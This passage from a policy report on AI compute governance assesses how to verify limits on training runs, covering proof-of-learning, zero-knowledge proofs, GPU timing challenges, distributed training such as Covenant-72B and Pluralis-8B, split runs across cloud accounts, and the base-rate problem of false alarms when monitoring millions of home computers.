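Memorisation of a training text can be measured as the average loss on unseen text minus the loss on that text. If the two losses are 3.0 and 2.8, memorisation is 0.2. In experiments with GPT-2 and with Pythia, a family of openly available language models, memorisation of a batch of data was on average highest at the checkpoint immediately after the network had trained on it, then faded. A verifier can look for the same pattern in a trainer's record. If the data and checkpoints don't match, the peak will be missing or in the wrong place.

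The test can also estimate how much of the declared data the trainer skipped. The verifier measures how much memorisation rises between two checkpoints, both for unseen texts and for texts that the trainer claims to have used. Suppose only 2 per cent of the claimed texts show a rise as small as the lowest 10 per cent of unseen texts do. Skipped texts should behave like unseen ones, so about 10 per cent of them should also show a rise that small. The trainer can therefore have skipped at most about 20 per cent (2 ÷ 10) of the claimed texts.

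Choi and colleagues report that their checks can take as little as 1.3 per cent of the computation used in the original training. They describe the checks as heuristics, and the verifier may still have to repeat some training steps. The checks can't reliably detect a change to only a few training examples. In the form the researchers tested, the verifier also sees the data and the weights, so a company would have to trust the verifier with both.

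*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol, Proof-of-Training-Steps, that checks training by repeating part of it while the run is still going on. After each step, an auditor repeats the update for only the last layers of the network and compares the new weights with the trainer's. The protocol is meant to catch an employee who slips harmful examples into a company's training data. In tests on language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, it detected batches in which 10 per cent of the examples were harmful.

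Checking a step this way is about three times as fast as training on it. It can't get much faster, because the auditor must still run the complete forward pass, which is a third of a training step's arithmetic. For a run of 10^25 operations, checking every step would take about 3 × 10^24 operations, more than the draft treaty allows for a training run. That seems like too much computation for routine monitoring of large runs, though an auditor could check only some of the steps.

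### Proofs that reveal nothing else

All these methods require the trainer to show someone its data or weights. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because it is a cryptographic way to show that a computation was done correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. The trainer first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights and data without disclosing them, and then proves that each update followed from the committed numbers. Unlike proof-of-learning, this method does not depend on a guess about how hard it is to construct a false training history.

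The obstacle is the amount of computation the trainer needs to produce a proof. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, says that proving training is much harder than proving inference, because training takes far more computation and every step depends on the last. Systems that can prove training steps for neural networks include Kaizen and ZKAudit, both from 2024. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the computation by proving only LoRA-style updates to a small part of a language model.

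*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent comparison and also proposes a new method. The times below come from different computers and tasks, so only the large differences mean much.

| System | What it proves | Size of network | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| ZKAudit | One training step | 3.5 million weights | 328 seconds | 0.006 seconds |
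| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One step of limited fine-tuning | A language model | 16.8 seconds | 0.008 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | The finished model's score on a test | 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41–59 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |

At 882 seconds a step, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take 102 days for a network less than a hundredth the size of a small language model. Proving the same number of steps of the limited fine-tuning would take just under two days. That might be acceptable for a company adapting an existing model, but no system in the comparison comes close to proving the full training of a large model.

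Liang and colleagues reduce the computation needed by leaving training out of the proof. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the trainer proves how well the model does on them. Since the weights are fixed before the auditor chooses, the trainer can't tune the model to the test. The reported times are sums of separate measurements of parts of the calculation, using artificial numbers. The method could support a rule about what a model can do, but not a limit on training compute, because an auditor can't tell from a model's score how many operations went into training the model, or whether the operator trained it or copied it.

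Even if zero-knowledge proofs took less compute, they would cover only the runs that an operator chooses to prove. To learn about any other computation, the verifier needs evidence about the chips themselves.

### Timing a GPU's answers

One way to show that a chip isn't secretly training is to give it so much other work that it has no spare capacity. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, by Saleh Monfared and colleagues, tests four kinds of task that could do this, on a T4 (a small data-centre GPU) and an H100. The verifier sends the GPU a problem, checks the answer and measures how long it took. Because the operator may control both the GPU and the computer it is in, the method uses none of the GPU's own counters.

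| Task | What the GPU has to do | What delays the answer | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Search for a number whose hash is below a target | Other work that uses the processor or memory | T4 |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large tables of numbers until a result meets a target | Other work on the units that multiply matrices | H100 |
| Delay chain | Square a number over and over, each time starting from the last result | Other work on the general arithmetic units | T4 |
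| Memory test | Compute a hash from random data stored in GPU memory | Moving that data elsewhere to free the memory | H100 |

The hash puzzle resembles cryptocurrency mining, so the time to solve it depends heavily on luck. If a free GPU takes ten seconds on average and a half-occupied one takes 20, the free GPU will still need more than 20 seconds in about 14 per cent of attempts, and the occupied one will finish within ten in 39 per cent. A single solving time is therefore weak evidence of whether a GPU is occupied. Over 20 puzzles, the free GPU would take about 200 seconds in total, give or take 45, and the half-occupied one about 400, give or take 90. Monfared and colleagues recommend using at least about 20 puzzles.

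The matrix puzzle depends on luck too, but it uses the parts of the chip that perform most of a language model's computation. The verifier can check that C equals A × B without repeating the multiplication. It picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A × (B × r) with C × r, allowing for rounding. A wrong product passes one such check at most half the time, and five at most one time in 32. For the tables in the experiment, which had 32,768 rows and columns, five checks take about 2,200 times less arithmetic than the multiplication.

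A delay chain's running time is much more predictable because parallel computing cannot skip any of its steps. The GPU runs many chains at once to keep its arithmetic units busy.

For the memory test, the verifier fills 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory with random data and asks for an answer at an unpredictable moment within each two-minute period. If the operator has moved the data to the computer's main memory, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. In the experiment, fetching the data added more than 350 milliseconds, and the two sets of response times were easy to tell apart.

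The other three tasks also slowed down when the GPU was running a language model at the same time. On the T4, a model that used nine gigabytes of memory delayed the hash puzzle more than one that used two. On the H100, a model with 72 billion weights took up so much memory that it displaced some of the verifier's data, which delayed the answer to the memory test.

In all of these tests, the competing work was inference. The delays show that something else was using the GPU, but there is no evidence that they would differ for training, a game or a simulation. Monfared and colleagues also set no thresholds and report no false-positive or detection rates. The tasks therefore can't replace a classifier. They seem most useful for chips that an operator has declared idle, where any competing work would be a reason to investigate.

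The tasks also take resources away from honest operators. The three computing tasks ran continuously, which raised power consumption, and the puzzles and delay chains noticeably slowed the language model. The memory test had little effect on power consumption or the model's speed, but it took up three-quarters of the memory. The remaining 20 gigabytes would be too small for ordinary training of a network with more than about 1.2 billion weights, at the 16 bytes per weight described earlier. A LoRA run on an 8-billion-weight model might still fit, since it needs about 16.5 gigabytes before activations.

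A correct answer also doesn't identify the GPU that produced it. The researchers propose a numerical fingerprint based on how a chip rounds its results, but all GPUs of the same model share it. A verifier would probably have to challenge all the operator's chips at once, so that no spare chip could answer for a busy one.

### On a personal computer

Proof-of-learning would run on a home computer, because a gaming GPU can save checkpoints as easily as a data-centre GPU, and with LoRA the checkpoints would be small. If the added weights are 0.4 per cent of an 8-billion-weight model, a checkpoint with its running averages takes about 0.4 gigabytes. A hobbyist could use such a record to show that a run had stayed below a limit, but would first have to disclose the run.

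Zero-knowledge proofs are practical at home mainly for the person checking them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* measured its checking times on a laptop, but producing the proof took 23.6 gigabytes of memory, more than most gaming cards have, even in the less demanding of two settings.

Gaming cards could in principle take weight snapshots, since Nvidia has already used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs. The main difficulty is the number of inspections. By Shavit's formula, it would take about 76 million a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching one run of 10^22 operations among ten million GPUs as fast as an H100. Shavit deliberately left personal computers out of the system and calls policing their use "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

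Timed challenges look better suited to home computers, because they need neither special hardware nor an honest owner. The T4 belongs to the same generation of chips as Nvidia's RTX 20 gaming cards, so the hash puzzle and the delay chain would presumably run on those too. But if an answer comes late while the owner is playing a game, the verifier learns only that the GPU is busy. The memory test would take up most of the memory the game needs. Running puzzles whenever the owner is away would avoid both problems, but a card drawing 300 watts for eight hours would use 2.4 kilowatt-hours a night to show that it was doing no other work.

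People also switch their computers off, so a verifier who gets no answer can't tell whether the machine is off or training with the network cable unplugged.

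## Training split across devices, sites and accounts

An operator can also divide a training run so that each monitor covers only a small part of it. The parts can run at the same time on machines in different places, under several accounts or with several cloud companies, or they can run one after another with gaps in between.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training*, a 2025 workshop paper, says that policy discussions often confuse two versions of training across distant machines. In one, a company spreads a run over several of its own data centres. In the other, a community pools machines that belong to many people. The company could declare its run to a verifier, but a community run may have nobody who controls more than a small share of the hardware. The paper warns that these trends could make training harder to detect and shut down.

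### Training with little communication

Ordinary training is impractical over home internet connections. For a network with 8.6 billion weights, the gradients take up about 17 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and the usual way of combining gradients moves about twice that much data over each machine's connection. At 200 megabits a second, this transfer would take 23 minutes for every weight update.

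Low-communication training reduces the traffic by letting each site train alone for many steps. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run that used this method. Each round had four stages:

1. All sites start with the same weights.
2. Each site trains for 30 steps on its own data. Every step has the usual forward pass, backward pass and optimiser update.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved and shares the largest changes with the others.
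4. Every site averages the changes it has received and applies the result, so that all sites again have the same weights.

For most of the run, the last stage was simply:

new shared weight = old shared weight + average change

If the shared weight is 2 and three sites finish their 30 steps at 2.6, 2.4 and 2.5, the average change is 0.5 and all three begin the next round at 2.5.

Each site sent only 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounded to two bits each, and carried most of the remainder over to the next round. This made each exchange 146 times smaller. Since the sites exchanged data once every 30 steps, total traffic was about 4,400 times less than if they had sent full gradients after every step.

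For a model with 72 billion weights, these settings imply that each site uploads about 2 gigabytes a round and downloads about 37 from 19 other sites. Lidin and colleagues report 20 minutes of computing per round and 70 seconds for everything else, with downloads limited to 500 megabits a second. At that speed, the downloads alone would take about ten minutes, so either the connections were faster or the sites exchanged less data than the settings imply.

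### The largest public runs

The compute figures below use the estimate of six operations per weight for each token.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Participants | Reported efficiency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 sites with eight H100s each | Computing 82.1% of the time |
| Psyche Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants only | – |
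| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 sites at a time, with at least eight B200s each | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | 63% of an H100 cluster's efficiency |

The efficiency figures measure different things. For INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, they give the share of time the GPUs spent computing rather than exchanging data. If Covenant's exchanges really took ten minutes, its figure would be about 67 per cent. The figure for Pluralis-8B compares the number of tokens processed per unit of computing capacity with the number in a data centre, and it implies that an operator would need about 59 per cent more capacity than in a data centre. That overhead is substantial but within the range that Gargiulo and Kulp measured for disguises on a single GPU.

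Covenant-72B performed about as well as older models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1 per cent, compared with 65.6 per cent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. This shows that a training run split across the internet can still produce a capable model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the run, because the models were trained on different data.

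Pluralis-8B is the closest precedent for training on personal computers. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026, *Agora*) divided the model's layers into seven stages and gave each machine the layers of one stage. Each batch passed forward through the stages and then back. The researchers compressed the traffic between stages about 100-fold, and machines with the same layers averaged a small fraction of their weights in the background. A GPU could therefore help train a model too large for its memory, and no participant ever had all the weights.

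During the 40-day run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the training. A verifier who found and switched off a few of the machines would probably not have stopped it either.

All four runs used more than 10^22 FLOP, so they would have needed approval under the draft treaty, but none reached 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the treaty prohibits training. Covenant-72B used about half that amount, which is about 1/200 of California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

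### What the monitors can still detect

Each Covenant site ran complete training steps on its own GPUs for 20 minutes at a time. Those GPUs should therefore still show signs of training, and a detector that recognises training on several GPUs in one machine might well recognise this too. But each site ran only 30 steps in 20 minutes, or one every 40 seconds, so a random five-second recording would contain part of a weight update only about one time in eight. Detectors would have to rely more on the forward and backward passes, which the GPUs probably repeated on small parts of each batch.

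Machines in the Pluralis run also computed forward and backward passes and updated their own layers. However, they had to wait for batches to arrive over the internet, so their load was probably less regular than in ordinary training. The experiments with counters and current probes did not include such machines, so it is unclear how similar the detection rates would be for them.

Traffic between sites is a weaker sign of training than traffic inside a data centre. With the settings above, a Covenant site uploaded an average of 1.6 megabytes a second, about 80,000 times less than the group of chips in Scher and Thiergart's Llama 3.1 example. In a day, the site would upload about 134 gigabytes and download 2.5 terabytes, which would be unusual for a household but not for a business server.

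The strict traffic limit that Scher and Thiergart propose would still be effective against this method. At one megabit a second, the downloads for a single round would take almost three and a half days.

The common rhythm also weakens, because distant sites don't wait for one another at every step. A meter on one building would detect only the GPUs there. Covenant's sites still paused together about every 21 minutes, and a verifier with readings from several of them could search for that pattern. Pluralis exchanged weights in the background, so its machines had no such pause.

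Splitting a training run hides its total size better than it hides anything else. Training Pluralis-8B took 2.6 × 10^22 operations, an average of about 8 × 10^19 on each of 330 machines. That average is less than a hundredth of the level at which monitoring begins under the draft treaty. A perfect detector on one machine would show that the machine's GPU was training, but not that hundreds of other machines were working on the same model.

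### Several accounts or cloud companies

Bank customers sometimes split a large transfer into smaller ones to avoid reporting rules, and cloud customers could split a training run for the same reason. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that regulators could detect such splitting. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host leading training runs, and that these companies check their customers' identities and share records of large jobs with one another or with a regulator.

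In their method, the cloud company first classifies every job by comparing three quantities with set thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between servers. A job above all three thresholds counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as potentially training. For a legal limit of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 FLOP for individual jobs, so that the method also catches the parts of a larger run.

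The method then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs. It combines jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the total exceeds the legal limit, or the combined speed is high enough to train a leading model in a few years, someone inspects the customer.

Suppose a customer runs four jobs of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, each with a different cloud company. Each job is below the legal limit of 10^26 FLOP but above the threshold for individual jobs. If the jobs ran in sequence, or exchanged enough data, the regulator would add them together, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and order an inspection.

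Seferis and Fist argue that operators can't disguise training from this classification, because they can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the operations that training needs. This is persuasive for large jobs, although they did not test the method on real ones. The same thresholds would also flag large simulations and inference services. They accept these false alarms because they expect the inspections to be manageable, since only a few companies can afford to train a leading model.

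A cloud company that wanted fewer inspections would have to distinguish training from inference more precisely. It would then face a problem that Rahman and Tajdari raise, which is that the defence against split runs fails if customers can disguise training from the company that hosts it. If one company mistakes training for inference, its share is missing from the total, even if all the others classify their jobs correctly. In the example above, missing one of the four jobs would leave a total of 9 × 10^25, just below the limit.

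The method also adds up jobs by customer, so the regulator has to know who each customer is. If an operator rents under another firm's name, the regulator has to discover the connection before it can combine their jobs. Cloud companies would also need to share their records, which Seferis and Fist say they currently do only partially. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* suggests that a government programme could organise this sharing. The article also argues that few companies could afford to build many small data centres, so the government could easily keep track of them. That argument doesn't apply to community runs, because their participants supply their own machines.

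Seferis and Fist say their method fails when the parts of a training run exchange almost no data, and that detection would be harder still if each part could be small. They considered this unlikely for leading models, partly because the experiments they cite had trained models with at most a billion weights, on four servers. The approach has since worked for Covenant-72B, a model 72 times as large.

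A Covenant site that took part throughout would have done about 2.8 × 10^22 operations, far below the suggested threshold of 10^24. A regulator with a legal limit of 10^24 could catch such a site by lowering the threshold for individual jobs to 10^22, but would still miss the average Pluralis machine. Nobody has yet shown that thousands of sites could train a model at the 10^26 level this way.

### Stages separated in time

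Running the training in stages leaves the most evidence. During each stage, the GPUs show all the usual signs of a large run, including heavy traffic and a shared rhythm. Staging hides only the run's total size, which the verifier can recover by keeping records of the stages and adding them up.

Showing that the stages belong together is harder. A company that runs five unrelated training jobs in a year may use as much computing as one that trains a single model in five stages, and under the method Seferis and Fist propose, inspectors would go to both. Copies of the weights could show whether the stages are connected, because each stage has to start from the weights the previous one produced. Proof-of-learning also requires a separate proof for any starting model, which serves the same purpose.

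Seferis and Fist assume that developers want to finish a leading model within about 18 months. They regard a rule as "effectively safe" if it forces a secret run to take three years or more, because the leading models will be more advanced by then. This standard makes sense if the aim is to stop a developer from secretly taking the lead. It offers less assurance under the draft treaty, which is meant to keep anyone from reaching a dangerous level of capability at all.

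### How many devices a split run would need

Pluralis-8B gives a rough idea of what one device can contribute. It processed about 170,000 tokens a second, which takes about 8.8 × 10^15 operations a second for a model of that size. That averages 2.7 × 10^13 operations a second for each of the 330 machines. Many were offline at any given moment, so those online probably did more, about 5 × 10^13 each if half were online.

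The number of device-days for a run is:

device-days = total operations ÷ (useful operations per second × 86,400)

If each device performs 5 × 10^13 useful operations a second, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 231,000 device-days, or some 2,300 devices for 100 days. At the lower figure of 2.7 × 10^13, it takes nearly twice as many devices for the same period. A run of 10^22 FLOP would need about 23 devices for 100 days at the higher speed. These estimates assume that the method works equally well at every size, although a run of 10^24 FLOP would use almost 40 times as much computation as the Pluralis-8B run.

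### Many chances to detect the run

A run on 2,300 devices also gives a verifier 2,300 chances to detect it. If errors on different devices are independent, these chances combine in the same way as Shavit's random inspections. A verifier with a 0.1 per cent chance of detecting the training on each device over the whole run would have a 90 per cent chance of detecting it on at least one (1 − 0.999^2300). Recording a single device repeatedly helps in the same way. A detector that flags 43 per cent of training windows would flag at least one of ten independent windows 99.6 per cent of the time.

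But the detector's errors on different devices are unlikely to be independent. All the devices in a split run would probably use the same software, so a disguise that evades detection on one GPU may evade it on many others. Detection rates in the experiments with counters and current probes varied widely from one disguise to another.

For example, suppose the detector flags 85 per cent of windows with one disguise and 1 per cent with another, and operators are equally likely to use either. The average is again 43 per cent. Over ten windows, the detector will almost certainly flag a run that uses the first disguise, but has only a 10 per cent chance of flagging one that uses the second. The overall chance of flagging a run is 55 per cent, far below the 99.6 per cent that independent errors would give.

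Checking ten more windows with the same detector would therefore help less than checking one with a different kind of evidence, such as network traffic or a copy of the weights. The mix of GPUs in a community run may also make detection easier, since a disguise that works on one GPU model won't necessarily work on another.

### Small clusters of gaming GPUs

The lower the limit on training, the more consumer hardware a verifier has to track. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calculates that 100 high-end gaming GPUs have about the same computing power as 33 H100s. A verifier checking the use of tens of AI chips would therefore also have to make sure that nobody had secretly assembled 100 gaming GPUs.

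At the optimistic efficiency assumed for the draft treaty, 33 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about three and a half days and 10^24 in just under a year. If the 100 gaming GPUs were in separate homes and each did 5 × 10^13 useful operations a second, they would take 23 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, which is still practical for a group of enthusiasts.

Baker and colleagues therefore limit their proposals to computing on the scale of thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. They say a much lower threshold could intrude on consumer hardware and would require more precise methods. Verifiers often rely on random samples and approximate measurements, so a small violation can be hard to distinguish from measurement error.

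Their definition of a large cluster includes chips in many locations, as long as one entity controls them all. A community run like Pluralis-8B would not meet that condition, however many machines joined it. It could still count as large-scale computing under a separate definition, which depends only on total computation, but the verifier would have to find the participants before adding up their computation.

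## False alarms when millions of devices are watched

To find the participants in a community run, a verifier would have to monitor the computers of a great many uninvolved people. Even a detector that is rarely wrong would then raise far more false alarms than true ones, because so few of the monitored devices would be breaking the rule. People tend to overlook the base rate, the share of devices breaking the rule, when they judge how good a test is.

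### The base-rate problem

Axelsson explained the problem in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), a paper about programs that look for intruders in computer systems. The paper starts with a medical test. One person in 10,000 has a certain disease, and the test gives the right answer for 99 per cent of the sick and 99 per cent of the healthy. If a million people take it, 99 of the 100 who are ill test positive, but so do 9,999 of the 999,900 who are well. Someone with a positive result therefore has only a 1 per cent chance of being ill. In general:

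precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

Axelsson then imagined an office with a few dozen computers that log a million records a day. If there are two intrusions a day and each affects ten records, 2 records in 100,000 come from an intruder. If a detector missed nothing and wrongly flagged 1 innocent record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it caught only 70 per cent of the intrusions, 58 per cent of its alarms would still be correct. But with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2 per cent would be correct, even if the detector missed nothing. When intrusions are this rare, the false-positive rate matters far more than the detection rate.

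Several of the intrusion detectors that Axelsson reviewed had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than this office could handle, though the best came close to a workable rate.

### A hundred million home computers

Suppose a regulator uses Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to monitor 100 million personal computers, of which 1,000 are taking part in forbidden training. In a laboratory, the classifier detected 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work. Nobody has measured either rate on computers in people's homes.

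If the detector gives one verdict on each computer, it correctly flags about 989 of the 1,000. It also flags 3.06 million of the 99,999,000 others. Precision is 0.03 per cent, or one true flag in about 3,100. A perfect detection rate would add only 11 true flags, while a lower false-positive rate would make a large difference:

| False-positive rate per computer | False flags | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|
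| 3.06% | 3,060,000 | 0.03% |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 100,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 10,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 1,000 | 50% |

The false-positive rate has to be about 1 in 100,000, or about 1/3,000 of the laboratory rate, for half the flags to be correct.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent, a flag makes it about 32 times more likely that a computer is in breach (98.9 ÷ 3.06). But the likelihood was only 1 in 100,000 to begin with, so the owner of a flagged computer is still almost certainly innocent.

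The same detector would have much higher precision in a data centre where breaches were common. If 1,000 of 10,000 GPUs were in breach, it would raise 989 true flags and about 275 false ones, a precision of 78 per cent.

### Windows, runs and devices

The calculation for home computers understates the false alarms because 3.06 per cent is an error rate per window. Rahman and Tajdari calculated it from 30-second windows, and a computer that is on all day produces 2,880 of them. At that rate, a computer that is not training AI would be falsely flagged an average of 88 times a day. If one flag were enough to accuse the owner, nearly every innocent owner would be accused within a day. To falsely flag only 1 in 100,000 computers a day, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 288 million per window.

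A verifier therefore has to decide what counts as one error, which Axelsson calls the unit of analysis problem. An error rate can refer to a window, a whole run of a program, or a device over a day or a year, and a rate that is acceptable for one may be far too high for another.

Converting one rate into another requires knowing how the errors cluster. Rahman and Tajdari's 3.06 per cent could mean that every program causes an occasional false flag, or that a few programs cause false flags nearly all the time. The first would be much easier to deal with, because the verifier could ignore isolated flags. In the second case, owners who happened to use one of those programs would be flagged nearly every time they used it.

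The little evidence available suggests that false alarms cluster in particular programs. When Kimpson tried a published classifier on new recordings, the classifier flagged every window of one permitted job and none of another. If a detector flagged one popular game in the same way, and 1 per cent of the 100 million owners played it, that game alone would lead to a million flagged computers.

### Waiting for more evidence

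The usual way to deal with isolated errors is a persistence rule, which raises an alarm only after several flags close together. Kimpson required flags in three of five successive windows. The effect of such a rule is easy to calculate if each window has an independent 3.06 per cent chance of a false flag. The table divides the day into 576 blocks of two and a half minutes, each containing five windows.

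| Rule | False alarms per computer per day | False alarms per day on 100 million computers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any flagged window | 88 | 8.8 billion |
| Three of the five windows in a block | 0.16 | 16 million |
| All five windows in a block | 0.000015 | 1,500 |

The strictest rule would nearly solve the problem and still catch undisguised training within minutes, but only if each computer's errors are independent of one another. If a game looks like training for a whole evening, it will trigger five flags in a row, and the rule removes none of these false alarms. In the extreme case, where all the errors come from the same 3.06 per cent of computers, the regulator would again face 3.06 million false alarms.

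Persistence rules also miss short runs. With 30-second windows, training has to last at least two and a half minutes to fill a block of five. Missing short runs matters little for a rule aimed at large ones, so the regulator could require flags over a much longer period, such as in more than half of a day's windows. This would remove most short-lived errors. It would also miss anyone who trained for 11 hours a day, though that schedule would stretch a 100-day run to about 218 days. And it would tend to miss a disguise that evades the detector more than half the time, such as the mixture of LoRA and inference that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught only 42.6 per cent of the time.

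Kimpson and colleagues found the same delay when they combined a day of simulated readings from a building's meter. When training runs used the better of two disguises, their method caught 44 per cent of them within the first hour, about half as many as it caught by the end of the day. Simply counting the flagged windows gave slightly fewer false alarms but caught fewer runs.

The method's false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent a day may be low enough for a few hundred data centres, but on 100 million home computers it would mean 100,000 false alarms a day. The method also compares each window with recordings of permitted work, so it would need recordings that resemble whatever each computer's owner is doing.

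The verifier can also raise the detector's threshold, which lowers the false-positive rate but lets more training go undetected. Rahman and Tajdari's headline results are for a single threshold, so they don't show how much training the classifier would still catch at 1 false flag in 100,000. Setting the threshold for that rate would take hundreds of thousands of recordings of permitted work, because the verifier needs to find the score that only 1 in 100,000 of them exceeds.

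### How much testing a low rate needs

A detector that makes no mistakes in a test may simply not have been tested for long enough. If its true false-positive rate is p, the chance of no false flags in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To support a claim that the rate is below p with 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be no more than 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 ÷ p

To show that a detector's false-positive rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000, the verifier needs about 300,000 trials without a false flag. A detector with exactly that rate would pass this test only one time in 20. To pass nine times in ten, a detector would need a rate of about 1 in 2.8 million. A test that allowed a few false flags would need more trials.

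The published tests are much smaller. The next table shows the lowest false-positive rate that each of the two main test sets could have supported if the detector had made no errors. One set is from Rahman and Tajdari, and the other is from Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. For each set, the table counts inference and non-AI work together.

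| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recordings of work other than training | 537 | 420 |
| Lowest rate supported, if every recording is independent | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Different jobs among those recordings | 56 | 42 |
| Lowest rate supported, if only different jobs count | 5% | 7% |

The last row is probably the better guide to unfamiliar software. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded each job ten times, and ten recordings of the same sorting program are little help in predicting how the detector would classify a game. Even by the larger count, the tests are more than 500 times too small to establish a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000.

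The sets would still be too small if each window were counted. Recording 300,000 separate 30-second windows would take 2,500 hours, and Rahman and Tajdari's whole collection, including the training, comes to only about 117 GPU-hours. Neighbouring windows from one program are also far from independent.

A regulator could get nearer to 300,000 independent trials by testing the detector on that many volunteers' computers. If it flagged 3.06 per cent of them, someone would have to find out what each of about 9,200 computers had been doing. New games and graphics drivers would also make the results out of date, so the regulator would have to keep testing.

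### What the test sets leave out

Even a large test would give the wrong false-positive rate if it covered the wrong programs. Rahman and Tajdari's paper and its appendix list no interactive games, and the closest workloads they include are rendering and video processing. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded even simpler non-AI jobs, as did Kimpson and colleagues, who simulated data centres. None of these studies therefore gives a false-positive rate for gaming, the most demanding thing that many people do with a GPU at home.

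Games may be hard to classify because many now run neural networks while they draw the scene. With DLSS 4, NVIDIA's graphics cards use a transformer, the type of network that underlies language models, to sharpen the picture and reduce its flaws. NVIDIA has also developed game characters controlled by small language models, some of which are meant to run on the player's computer. According to NVIDIA's *RTX KIT FAQ*, more than 700 games and applications use technology from RTX Kit, its collection of graphics tools, although not all of that technology involves a neural network.

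Rahman and Tajdari's classifier and Gargiulo and Kulp's both decide first whether a job is AI, then whether the AI work is training or inference. A modern game can run AI and other computation within the same sixtieth of a second. If a classifier labels the game as AI, it must then choose between training and inference for a pattern that is mostly neither. Some of the features it uses could mislead it. For example, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier considers how fast memory use grows, and memory use also grows when a game loads a new level. Nobody has tested whether this would cause false flags in practice.

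Rahman and Tajdari's results give slight reason to expect more errors on consumer hardware. They built a separate classifier for each GPU model and tested it on other runs from the same model. Accuracy was at least 99.4 per cent on every data-centre chip. The two lowest scores were both on consumer cards, 97.6 per cent on the RTX 5090 gaming card and 95.1 per cent on the RTX 4050 laptop, even though the tests included no games. Some of those errors were missed training rather than false alarms, and accuracy on the laptop was higher when the classifier learned from the other eight models instead.

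Axelsson noticed a similar gap in a large American evaluation of intrusion detectors. When the evaluators introduced new kinds of attack, detection rates fell sharply but false-alarm rates did not rise. Axelsson suspected this was because the evaluators had varied the attacks but not the harmless background traffic, so the detectors were never tested on unfamiliar innocent behaviour. Research on training detectors has a similar imbalance. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 kinds of disguise, each on a classifier trained without it, but kept the permitted work much the same. For home computers, it would be more useful to test classifiers on 20 kinds of game they were not trained on.

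### Correct flags on lawful training

Some flags would correctly identify training but give no reason to act. For example, a game that uses NVIDIA's Neural Radiance Cache trains a small network while the player explores. This could become more common because NVIDIA now offers developers RTX Neural Shaders, a framework for training and running small networks inside a game's graphics code. Hobbyists also train when they adapt an image generator with LoRA, and no proposed rule forbids this.

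Suppose 1 per cent of the 100 million owners do something of this kind. A flawless detector would then flag a million law-abiding people along with the 1,000 in breach, so only 0.1 per cent of its flags would point to a violation. Better recordings or a better classifier can't reduce the number of law-abiding people flagged, since the classifier is already right every time. To reduce it, the regulator has to change what it is looking for.

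The obvious change is to set a minimum amount of training. Adapting an 8-billion-weight language model with LoRA on 10 million tokens takes about 3 × 10^17 operations, which would take roughly two hours on a GPU that does 5 × 10^13 useful operations a second. The average machine in the Pluralis run contributed about 8 × 10^19 operations, which would take the same GPU 18 or 19 days. If the regulator ignored anything under a few days of heavy training, it would exclude nearly all games and most hobby projects but still catch many of the Pluralis machines. The organisers of a forbidden run could then recruit more people and ask less of each, but they would need about 250 times as many computers to bring the average contribution down to that of the LoRA example.

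A minimum would not establish whether a flagged owner had broken a rule. At the same speed, one GPU would need more than six years of continuous training to reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins under the draft treaty. Almost any home computer in breach would therefore be part of a larger run, and a detector that monitors only that computer could not distinguish it from one that had spent the same two weeks on a private project.

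### A second check

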